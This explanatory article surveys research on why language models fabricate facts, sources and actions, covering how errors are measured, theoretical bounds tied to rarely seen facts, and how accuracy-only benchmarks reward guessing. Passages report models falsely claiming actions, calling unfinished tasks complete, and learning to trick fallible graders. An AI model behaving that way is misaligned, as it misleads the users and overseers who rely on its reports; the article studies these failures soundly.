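# Why language models still fabricate after reinforcement learning: the measurements and the explanations

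## What fabrication is, how it is counted and how models are trained

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of what they write is correct, but they also produce fabrications, which are specific false statements presented as true, such as a birthday for someone whose birthday appears nowhere in the training text, a court case that no court ever decided, or an account of a software test that never ran. Researchers more often use the word "hallucination", which covers any plausible false output. Developers train every chatbot further before release, partly to get rid of fabrications, and this has made them rarer in many models but has not eliminated them.

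In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from 2002. DeepSeek's chatbot named a thesis on algebraic methods at Harvard in 2005, and Meta's Llama named one on learning and playing games at MIT in 2007. None gave the right title or year, and none had searched the web. They also asked a DeepSeek model for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

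Fabricated answers have the same form as correct ones, which is why people believe them. *Lecture 9* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, includes an example. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for, one of its suggestions was "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which fits the letters but does not exist.

### Facts, sources and actions

Readers have to check different kinds of fabrication against different records. An invented fact, such as a wrong birthday, can be checked in a reference work. An invented source is a book, article or judgment that nobody wrote, and can be checked in a library catalogue or court database. The dissertation titles are both invented facts and invented sources. An invented action is a model's false report of what it did. The only good evidence for checking it is a log of what the software did, which users often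 cannot see.

OpenAI has described this last kind in its own products. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety tests released with the model, states that the earlier model o3 sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, reported unfinished tasks as complete and made up past experiences. Earlier models also invented information when a tool such as a web browser failed, so OpenAI built tests in which it switched the tools off.

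Fabrications also differ in what they misrepresent. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) separates open-domain errors, which are confident false claims about the world, from closed-domain errors, in which the user tells the model to work only from a supplied text and the model adds something the text does not contain, such as an extra clause in a summary of a contract. Kalai and colleagues draw a similar distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or reality. In their example of an intrinsic hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

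The two pairs do not match exactly, because a model that adds a true but unsupported detail to a summary makes a closed-domain error without contradicting anything. The distinction matters for measurement because a model can do well on supplied documents and badly on questions it answers from memory. A grader who has the document can check a summary against it, but checking a claim about the world requires outside evidence.

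### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives passages from a very large text collection and predicts each next word. Training adjusts the model to make the word that actually followed more probable. Loosely speaking, this rewards resemblance to the text, and nobody marks individual statements as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short companion to a paper by Kalai and colleagues, points out that spelling follows patterns a larger model can learn, while a pet's birthday follows no pattern. Kalai and colleagues' paper bases its theory of where fabrication starts on that difference.

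A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually beginning with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example conversations with good replies, and the model learns to imitate them by the same word-by-word prediction. Training rewards the model for matching the examples, and only the people who write or select them check whether they are true, before training starts. That check does not cover what the model knows. If an example gives a confident answer about an obscure chemist, and the model learned nothing about that chemist in pretraining, it may learn to sound confident about things it doesn't know.

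In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the model writes its own replies, and people compare two or more replies to the same request and pick the better one. Since people cannot read millions of replies, developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which scores each new reply by predicting what people would prefer. Training then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-scoring replies. Because the score reflects predicted approval, a made-up citation lowers it only if the raters tended to notice made-up citations, or if the reward model can detect them in some other way. Kalai and colleagues credit RLHF and related methods with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A rater has a fair chance of recognising those errors without looking anything up, but would usually have to check the source to catch a wrong page number.

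Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model for correct answers instead of answers judged likely to win approval. Developers choose problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes out its working, and the program rewards it if the final answer is correct. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on that answer, so a false step on the way to a correct result does not reduce the reward, and "I don't know" receives zero, the same as a wrong answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this stage, the model writes several replies to one question and the checker scores each of them. Training then makes the replies that scored better than the rest of the group more likely and those that scored worse less likely.

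In practice, developers mix these stages. For GPT-5, OpenAI added tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded the model for replies that admitted this. The name of a stage is therefore less informative than the details of what it rewarded. In the document describing this training, OpenAI also warns that reinforcement learning can teach a model to sound overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, because a successful trick earns a high reward.

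### Four ways to count

Researchers mostly count fabrications by asking models short questions with a single correct answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known set, SimpleQA. It has 4,326 questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. A grading model compares each reply with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted.

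These marks give four measures. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, the error rate is the share it answers wrongly, and the abstention rate is the share on which it gives no specific answer. The conditional hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, defines it as wrong answers divided by the sum of wrong answers, abstentions and partly correct answers. SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers, so the sum there is wrong answers plus abstentions.

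OpenAI illustrates the first three measures with two of its small reasoning models, o4-mini and its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini, both without web access. The last row of the table comes from dividing figures in the other rows.

| Measure on SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | 75% | 26% |
| Abstention rate | 1% | 52% |
| Conditional hallucination rate | 75 ÷ 76, about 99% | 26 ÷ 78, about 33% |

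On a leaderboard that lists only accuracy, o4-mini ranks two points above the newer model, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. When o4-mini didn't give the right answer, it almost always gave a wrong one, whereas the newer model did so about a third of the time and otherwise abstained. If a correct answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a twenty-fifth of a point. That penalty is probably too small for any practical use of factual answers.

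The error rate and the conditional rate can also rank models differently. Wei and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview answered 48.1% of all questions wrongly, against 63.4% for the smaller o1-mini. But o1-preview abstained on only 9.2% of questions, against 28.5% for o1-mini, so its conditional rate comes out higher, at about 84% against 69%. Someone putting SimpleQA questions to both models would get fewer false answers from o1-preview because it gets far more of them right. On the questions it did not get right, though, it was more likely than o1-mini to make something up. The error rate is therefore more useful to someone using the model, while the conditional rate is closer to what a researcher wants to know about training.

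"Hallucination rate" is used for three different quantities. OpenAI uses it in its system cards for the error rate, and Artificial Analysis uses it for the conditional rate. When OpenAI measured GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, it used the term for the percentage of individual factual claims that contained an error.

Calibration, the agreement between how confident a model is and how often it is right, needs a different test. Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. A calibrated model would be right about 75% of the time when it stated 75% confidence, but the models consistently overstated their chances. The researchers also asked a model each question 100 times and measured how often it gave its most common answer. By that measure o1-preview was close to calibrated, so how often it repeated an answer gave information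 about its accuracy that the stated percentage did not.

None of these figures measures how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues kept a question in SimpleQA only if at least one of four OpenAI model replies to it was incorrect, which makes the set hard by design. They also estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are faulty.

### Comparing before and after

To find out whether a kind of training reduced fabrication, one has to compare a model before and after it, but the measured rate also depends on things other than training, most obviously the choice of questions. In OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o4-mini has an error rate of 75.0% on SimpleQA and 36.1% on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

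The measured error rate also depends on how replies are graded. When Wei and colleagues asked which Dutch player scored in a certain World Cup match, their rules marked a reply that named both the right player and a wrong one as incorrect, however much it hedged. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, instead counts a hedged reply as not attempted if it names several candidates and commits to none. This change lowers both the error rate and the conditional rate without any change in the model. Graders also make mistakes. OpenAI's automatic grader for the ChatGPT-style prompts agreed with human checkers on 75% of claims, though when the company inspected the results, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the humans did.

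Access to search can change a result more than a new generation of model does. On *HalluHard* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations, Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. The rate dropped from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose slightly on coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%. Someone who tested an old model without search and a new one with it would find an improvement on most subjects but couldn't tell how much of it came from training.

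A model's published scores can change even when its name does not. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini gives o4-mini a hallucination rate of 48% on PersonQA. The gpt-oss card, published four months later, gives 36.1%, with accuracy almost unchanged at 36%. OpenAI gives no cause for this change, but its system cards warn that figures for models already in service come from their latest versions and may differ from those at launch. The error rate of o3 on SimpleQA also fell, from 51% in April to 46% in August. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking, had an error rate of 40%, which is six points below o3's August figure and eleven below its April figure.

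## Why errors gather on rarely seen facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues turn the contrast between spelling and birthdays into a theorem in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, May 2026). The theorem sets a lower limit on how often a pretrained model will write false statements. They derive it by showing that writing a valid statement is at least as hard as deciding whether a finished statement is valid, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones.

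### Sorting valid statements from errors

The theorem starts from all the plausible statements of some kind and divides them into valid statements and errors. Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test. Half of its items come from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can do the sorting because it assigns a probability to every text. A statement counts as "valid" if its probability is above a threshold, and as an "error" otherwise. The threshold is one divided by the number of possible errors. In words, Theorem 1 is:

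*error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid statements ÷ possible errors) − calibration gap*

The error rate here is the probability that a text the model writes is false. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the model puts on the wrong side of the threshold.

The factor of two comes from the make-up of the test. Suppose there are 1,000 possible errors, so that each makes up 1/2,000 of the test. The model mistakes an error for a valid statement only if it gives that error a probability above a threshold of 1/1,000, so it writes the error at least twice as often as the error appears in the test. The model can also go wrong by giving true statements too low a probability. If it is calibrated, the statements below the threshold have about the same total probability as they do in the training text. Valid statements can account for very little of that total, because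 none of them can have a probability above 1/1,000, so the rest falls on errors.

For most arbitrary facts, the ratio of valid statements to possible errors is tiny. For a birthday, it is 1 to 364. The ratio only matters where a large share of the plausible statements are true, because a guess there is often right. The calibration gap is the difference between how often the model writes texts that it rates above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training text.

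The bound can be very close to the model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test, so its misclassification rate is one half. The minimum error rate is twice that, minus 1/364, which is 363/364. The model's actual error rate is 364/365.

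The theorem allows for a model that always answers "I don't know" and so never states a falsehood. Santosh Vempala, one of the theorem's authors, raised this case as an objection in a talk on the work with OpenAI. Such a model writes one sentence far more often than the training text does, so its calibration gap is large and the bound falls to zero. But pretraining works against such models. Kalai and colleagues show that if the gap were not zero, multiplying the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a common factor would bring the model closer to the training text. Training that has reached a local optimum should therefore have closed the gap, provided the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment.

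As the 2025 preprint from OpenAI points out, the errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of language. The same bound applies to any model fitted that way, whether or not it produces text one word at a time.

The bound links false statements to errors in sorting true statements from false ones, so anything that makes sorting fail will also cause false statements. One cause is the lack of a pattern, as with birthdays. Another is a model that represents the subject badly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It will therefore choose wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" at least half the time, however much text it learns from. Modern models have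 a milder version of this problem when they count letters, because they process text in chunks called tokens.

### Facts that appear once

Applying the bound to birthdays requires knowing how many of them the model has never seen. Nobody can count these directly, but Alan Turing devised a way to estimate them, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item drawn is new roughly equals the share of the sample made up of items that appeared exactly once. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday notices name a person who appears in no other notice, the chance that the next notice names someone new is about 20%.

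Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the share of facts that appear exactly once in the pretraining data. They conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Capitals of countries appear many times, so their singleton rate is close to zero. The theorem therefore sets almost no minimum error rate for them, and in practice models rarely get them wrong.

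The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the birthdays missing from the data as if they were drawn at random after training. It can do this because training cannot depend on answers that are not in the data. On those birthdays, the model's sorting is no better than a coin toss, so it is wrong half the time on average. These errors equal half the unseen share, and doubling them gives the whole share.

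The full bound is the singleton rate minus the calibration gap, a term for the number of possible wrong answers, and a term for sampling error. For birthdays, the wrong-answer term is about half a percentage point. The sampling term shrinks as the number of training examples grows. It is about 12 points with a million examples, which would cut a bound of 20% to less than 8%, and about half a point with a billion. The 20% figure therefore holds only for very large datasets.

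Adding plenty of "I don't know" replies to the training text would not solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for them. A calibrated model abstains as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time. The supplement describes a simple learner that memorises every answer it has seen and, on unseen questions, abstains and guesses in the same proportions. It is calibrated, and its error rate is close to the singleton rate, so no general theorem could set the bound much higher.

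The idea goes back to Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that composes such sentences freely will nearly always describe lunches that never happened. They proved that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts seen exactly once in the training data ("monofacts"), minus miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

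Unlike the newer theorem, this earlier one did not cover prompts or abstentions. It also relied on strong assumptions: each document contains at most one fact, every fact in the training data is true, falsehoods far outnumber truths, and no unseen statement is much more likely than the others. *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, examines when these bounds are informative. If unseen statements are assumed to be equally likely to be true, but not to come up equally often, the error term grows with the size of the training collection. Once the collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen plausible statements, the bound is no longer informative.

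### Why the bound does not make fabrication inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to calibrated models, so they warn readers not to conclude from the word "must" in their title that hallucination is inevitable. Post-training can trade calibration for fewer false statements. Kalai and Vempala reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that the model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. This is only a loose check, because their notion of calibration concerns the facts in freely written text, which is much harder to measure. In his talk, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so because tests reward guessing.

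The singleton rate does not easily explain invented references. Publishers and scholars advertise their work, so an article's title usually appears on the author's web page, in a curriculum vitae, in indexes and in other articles. The singleton rate for references should therefore be low, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and Vempala acknowledged this in 2023 and suggested that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. The *Nature* paper also attributes invented references to poor model fit, and notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

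This explanation is consistent with the theorem, but it makes the singleton rate less useful. The rate gives a minimum, and a model can fabricate much more often than that for reasons the rate doesn't measure. One can attribute any excess to poor fit, but neither paper shows how to calculate in advance how large it will be in a modern model.

### Changing how often facts repeat

The most direct test is to control how often facts appear in the training data and then count the model's falsehoods. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, did this with two kinds of model. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 records. Each record listed an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year, and they varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate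 rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

Errors rose with the share of monofacts, as the theorem leads one to expect, but only half as steeply as its simple version suggests. The bound allows this because miscalibration lowers it, and miscalibration rose along with the share of monofacts. Miao and Kearns also found that the exact relationship varied considerably with the type of model and data, so they did not try to turn the bound into a formula for predicting error rates.

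They then fine-tuned four small transformer models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. The share of facts that appeared only once ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models hallucinated less and learned faster when more of the biographies were repeated.

Miao and Kearns then made the models overconfident on purpose. In one run with T5-Small, they trained normally for the first two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. The share of monofacts in the data stayed at about 28%, but the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. If the theory is right, the rate should fall, because the extra repetition shifts probability towards facts the model has learned well and away from the uncertain region where it hallucinates.

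The intervention had drawbacks. Accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, whereas without the repetition it kept rising slowly. The result also depended on the type of model. GPT-2, which is closer in design to today's chatbots, hallucinated more when the repetition came at the end and 8–10% less when it came at the start. A model may also start bringing up the repeated facts where they don't belong. The preprint from OpenAI cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on a related trade-off: for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

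The *Nature* paper cites this study as largely corroborating the link between hallucination, the singleton rate and calibration. The study supports the direction of the effect, and it is better evidence of cause than a correlation in a released model because the experimenters controlled the repetition. But the models date from 2019 and 2020, and the facts were short and artificial. The study's reviewers were also close to the theory. The published version lists them as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala.

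### Popular and obscure subjects

Only a commercial model's developers can count how often a fact appears in its training data, so most researchers use popularity as a substitute. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), by Mallen and colleagues, introduced PopQA, the best-known question set of this type. They sampled facts from Wikidata, a public database, turned them into questions and calculated each subject's popularity. According to the summary in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), popularity predicted whether a model's memory was reliable. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) measured frequency more directly by counting relevant documents in the pretraining data, and found that accuracy rose with the number of documents. Sun and colleagues also found that models struggled with rare facts, using a test called Head-to-Tail.

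*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorts answers into correct ones, wrong ones that draw on something the model associates with the subject, and wrong ones with no such link. For the least popular subjects, 5% of answers were correct and 94% were wrong with no link. For the most popular, 52% were correct and 34% were wrong with no link, but errors that drew on an association rose from 1% to 14%. People probably ask about famous subjects more often than obscure ones, so errors that draw on an association may be more common in everyday use than in tests.

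*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found that a failure to store rare facts no longer explains why the strongest models get them wrong, though the evidence above fits that explanation. The researchers tested storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction, such as where a band played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it was right more than half the time on each of the four questions.

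GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. But without time to reason before answering, such models failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show that the difference between popular and obscure subjects was mostly in recall. The last row adds the reported gains from reasoning to the row above it.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-viewed fifth of pages | Least-viewed fifth of pages | Gap in points |
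|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Stored facts recalled directly | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Stored facts recalled after reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). On multiple-choice questions, models did about as well or better in reverse, so they could recognise answers that they failed to produce. Frequency in the training data can't fully explain the gap in recall, because both questions concern the same fact.

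Most of these failures count as fabrication, because a model that could not recall a fact nearly always gave a wrong answer. The instructions asked for an answer only, and under 5% of replies were abstentions, partly correct or impossible to check.

Calderon and colleagues show that many errors on rare facts, like the invented references, are failures of the model to use what it has learned. A developer who blamed missing data for every wrong answer about an obscure person would therefore misdiagnose many of them. The study does not refute the singleton theorem, which concerns facts that the model could not have learned. Even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent by web standards, and the facts on it may well appear more than once in the training data.

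*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also complicates the link between frequency and error. It used questions that offered two scientists as candidates, and measured fame by Wikipedia page views, page length and external links. Every model setting made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what one would expect if models went wrong by picking a famous name over the right one. The GPT model at its high setting, for example, had an error rate of 8.20% in those cases and 13.52% in the others. Errors were also rarer when at least one candidate was among the most famous 1%. Familiarity seems to help even when it is with the wrong candidate, perhaps because a model that knows a good deal about someone can rule that person out. *When the Wrong Key Wins* accordingly looks beyond rarity to the strength of competing associations to explain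 why a model can get each part of a question right and still choose the wrong name when it combines them.

The clearest exception comes from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), which examined how models assign codes from SNOMED CT, a catalogue that gives each medical concept a number. The researchers estimated how common each concept was from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of hallucinated codes was −0.04, so frequency would account for less than 0.2% of the variation in that rate.

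The choice of frequency measure may be part of the reason. Discharge summaries are mostly confidential, and doctors write the name of a condition in them, not its code. The code for a common illness might therefore seldom appear on the web. If so, the result is compatible with the theory, but it also shows that people's familiarity with a subject can be a poor guide to what is in a model's training data.

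### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Supervised fine-tuning can add to the problem when the example replies contain facts the model did not learn in pretraining. According to the OpenAI preprint, Gekhman and colleagues found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) that fine-tuning on novel information can at first lower the hallucination rate but later raise it. A developer who checks the model early may therefore see only the improvement.

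Kang and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. Miao and Kearns cite their work as evidence that supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar data increases hallucination. The model may be learning to sound confident about facts it hasn't learned, as in the case of the obscure chemist. Calderon and colleagues mention another possibility from earlier research, that new facts interfere with the model's use of facts it had already learned.

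In their fine-tuning experiment, Miao and Kearns used biographies of people who did not exist, so every fact was new to the models. The models produced fewer falsehoods when these facts appeared several times. This suggests that a handful of obscure facts, each appearing in a single example reply, is about the worst material for fine-tuning. But the experiment did not compare new facts with familiar ones, so it can't show how much harm came from the facts being new.

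### Whether scale and search close the gap

Larger models store more rare facts. In the Gemma 3 family, Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts a model had not stored and could not answer fell from 85% at one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 23% at 27 billion. Recall did not keep up, so as the models grew, a larger share of their remaining errors concerned facts they had stored but could not produce. Scale has therefore narrowed the gap between popular and rare facts much more in storage than in answers, and the 21-point gap in direct recall remains in Gemini 3 Pro.

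Time to reason narrows that gap further, mainly by helping models recall facts they have already stored. With that time, the reasoning-trained models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of those they had not stored.

Software provides a different test of scale, because training data contains nothing about a package that does not exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models on requests they should have refused. Some asked for things that are impossible in theory, and others relied on plausible names of things that do not exist. On the theoretical impossibilities, the fabrication rate fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% in those of 80 billion or more. On the plausible names, it fell only from 88% to 61%. For invented JavaScript and Rust packages, the largest models still fabricated on 85%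 of prompts.

This is close to the contrast between spelling and birthdays. A model can learn the rules that make a task impossible, but no rule separates a real package name from a well-chosen fake one. The comparison across sizes mixes models with different training, so some of the improvement may not come from size. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the only pair that shared a training recipe, had the same overall rate of 46% despite their difference in size.

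Search reduces the need for a model to remember rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that retrieved text helped most on the least popular subjects, as *When the Wrong Key Wins* reports, so it narrows the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular subjects. *When Not to Trust Language Models* also explored retrieving text only for the questions that need it, and cites earlier evidence that models can ignore retrieved text and rely on memory. Under Kalai and Vempala's theory, search would help even without new information, because a model could use a database built only from its training data to look up a title it had stored badly.

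Search cannot help with a fact that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues give the example of unlisted birthdays. When asked for one, a model can avoid a false answer only by abstaining.

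## Why accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

When someone asks for an unlisted birthday, "I don't know" is the best answer a model can give, but most tests mark it the same as an invented date. Kalai and colleagues, whose theorem explains how such errors start in pretraining, argue in their *Nature* paper that this grading helps the errors survive post-training. Developers compare models by their test scores, and a model that guesses scores higher on an accuracy test than one that abstains.

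### What a guess is worth

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing would earn the model about ten more points than abstaining and produce about 3,640 false birthdays.

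"Why Language Models Hallucinate", a 2025 preprint from OpenAI, proves that abstaining never has the highest expected score under accuracy-only grading. This holds whatever probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. The proof doesn't depend on how the model works, so it also covers models that can search the web. When a search turns up nothing conclusive, a guess still scores better on average than abstaining.

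If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero only when p is greater than t = L/(1 + L), so a model should answer only when its confidence is above t. The table shows this calculation for a model that is 30% sure of the year in which an engineer won an award.

| Penalty for an error (L) | Confidence needed (t) | Average score of a guess at p = 0.3 | Better choice |
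|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Guess |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.3 − 6.3 = −6.0 | Abstain |

For this question, guessing has a lower expected score than abstaining once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 3/7 of a point, so even a mild deduction would make abstaining the model's best reply. An examiner can also choose the confidence threshold t above which the model should answer, then set the penalty at t/(1 − t). The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

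A few extra tests for hallucination therefore won't help much unless the main tests change. OpenAI's preprint contrasts guessing with the habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit because dropping the word barely affects a model's other scores, whereas a model that stops guessing loses points on every accuracy test.

### How popular benchmarks mark "I don't know"

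The OpenAI preprint reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". Eight of the ten come from two leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two are SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, abstaining may score lower than guessing. Under the grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in any meaningful way gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

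Several of the benchmarks use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, so the expected score from bluffing can be higher than the chance of being right. Humanity's Last Exam also reports how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a model could get a perfect result on that measure by answering every question wrongly with a stated confidence of 0%.

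The survey is good evidence about the tests that developers advertised in mid-2025. OpenAI notes that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included results for several of them. But the survey covers only ten prominent tests, and HELM's larger collection includes some that do reward uncertainty. In one question from a test for bias, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing. A model asked who probably planted the bomb gets credit for answering that nobody can tell. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds little independent support to the survey. It lists eight of the same ten benchmarks as giving no credit for uncertainty, but the analysis it cites is from 2023 and can't have covered Humanity's Last Exam, which came out in 2025.

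"Nine out of ten" also overstates how many of these tests reward fabrication. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as writing at least 300 words without commas, and such tasks seldom give a model reason to abstain. A software patch can fail its tests without the model making any false statement. The argument fits best where a test asks for a fact or result that the model may not know, as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam do.

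### Putting the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose an open rubric, in which each test question states how the grader will score correct answers, errors and abstentions. School examinations have long used similar rules. India's JEE and NEET deduct points for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did, and candidates know this before they start. The version in the OpenAI preprint adds a sentence to each question that instructs the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t and lists the points for each kind of reply.

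Researchers had already penalised errors in specialised tests, usually without telling the model. A higher hidden penalty favours more cautious models, so developers have reason to disagree about its size. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust its caution and do best at every penalty level. The preprint calls this behavioural calibration. Outsiders can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers at different penalty levels, without asking for its confidence in each answer. The preprint also recommends adding stated penalties to tests that developers already care about, including SWE-bench, rather than creating a new test that they can ignore.

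In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues tried this with all of SimpleQA on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, a GPT-5 model, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each question with stated penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They also ran it with no scoring rule and scored those answers at each of the four penalties. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the answers. They also tested a simple fix in which the model is asked the same question twice and the reply is "I don't know" if its answers disagree.

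The fix lowered every model's accuracy. GPT-5's fell from 0.49 to 0.42, a loss of seven correct answers per hundred questions. When wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1, the fix raised every model's score, and GPT-5's rose from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the fix, even though it helps anyone for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

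At penalties of 3 and 9, all four unmodified models scored below zero, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reports that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though evidently not enough. SimpleQA is hard by design, so these scores don't mean the models would do more harm than good in ordinary use.

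The experiment supports the claim that accuracy tests discourage a useful fix, because the same fix lowered the score under accuracy-only marking and raised it under different marking. It does not test whether accuracy-only marking made the models guess in the first place, since the researchers did not retrain them.

### Models that ignore the stated penalty

Other researchers have found that models respond much less to stated penalties. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 models the penalty for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medicine) and GPQA (advanced science), and the penalties were 1, 5, 25 and 100 points. The models typically abstained on less than 1% of questions and answered more than 10% wrongly. Abstention stayed near zero as the penalty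 rose, and models trained for reasoning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the rest.

How bad it is to answer nearly everything depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. A model that answers every question and gets 10% wrong averages 0.4 at a penalty of 5, falls below zero once the penalty passes 9, and averages −9.1 at a penalty of 100. On an easy test, answering nearly everything is defensible at the lower penalties, though a model that could identify its weakest answers would score higher by withholding them. At penalties of 25 and 100, it is a bad policy.

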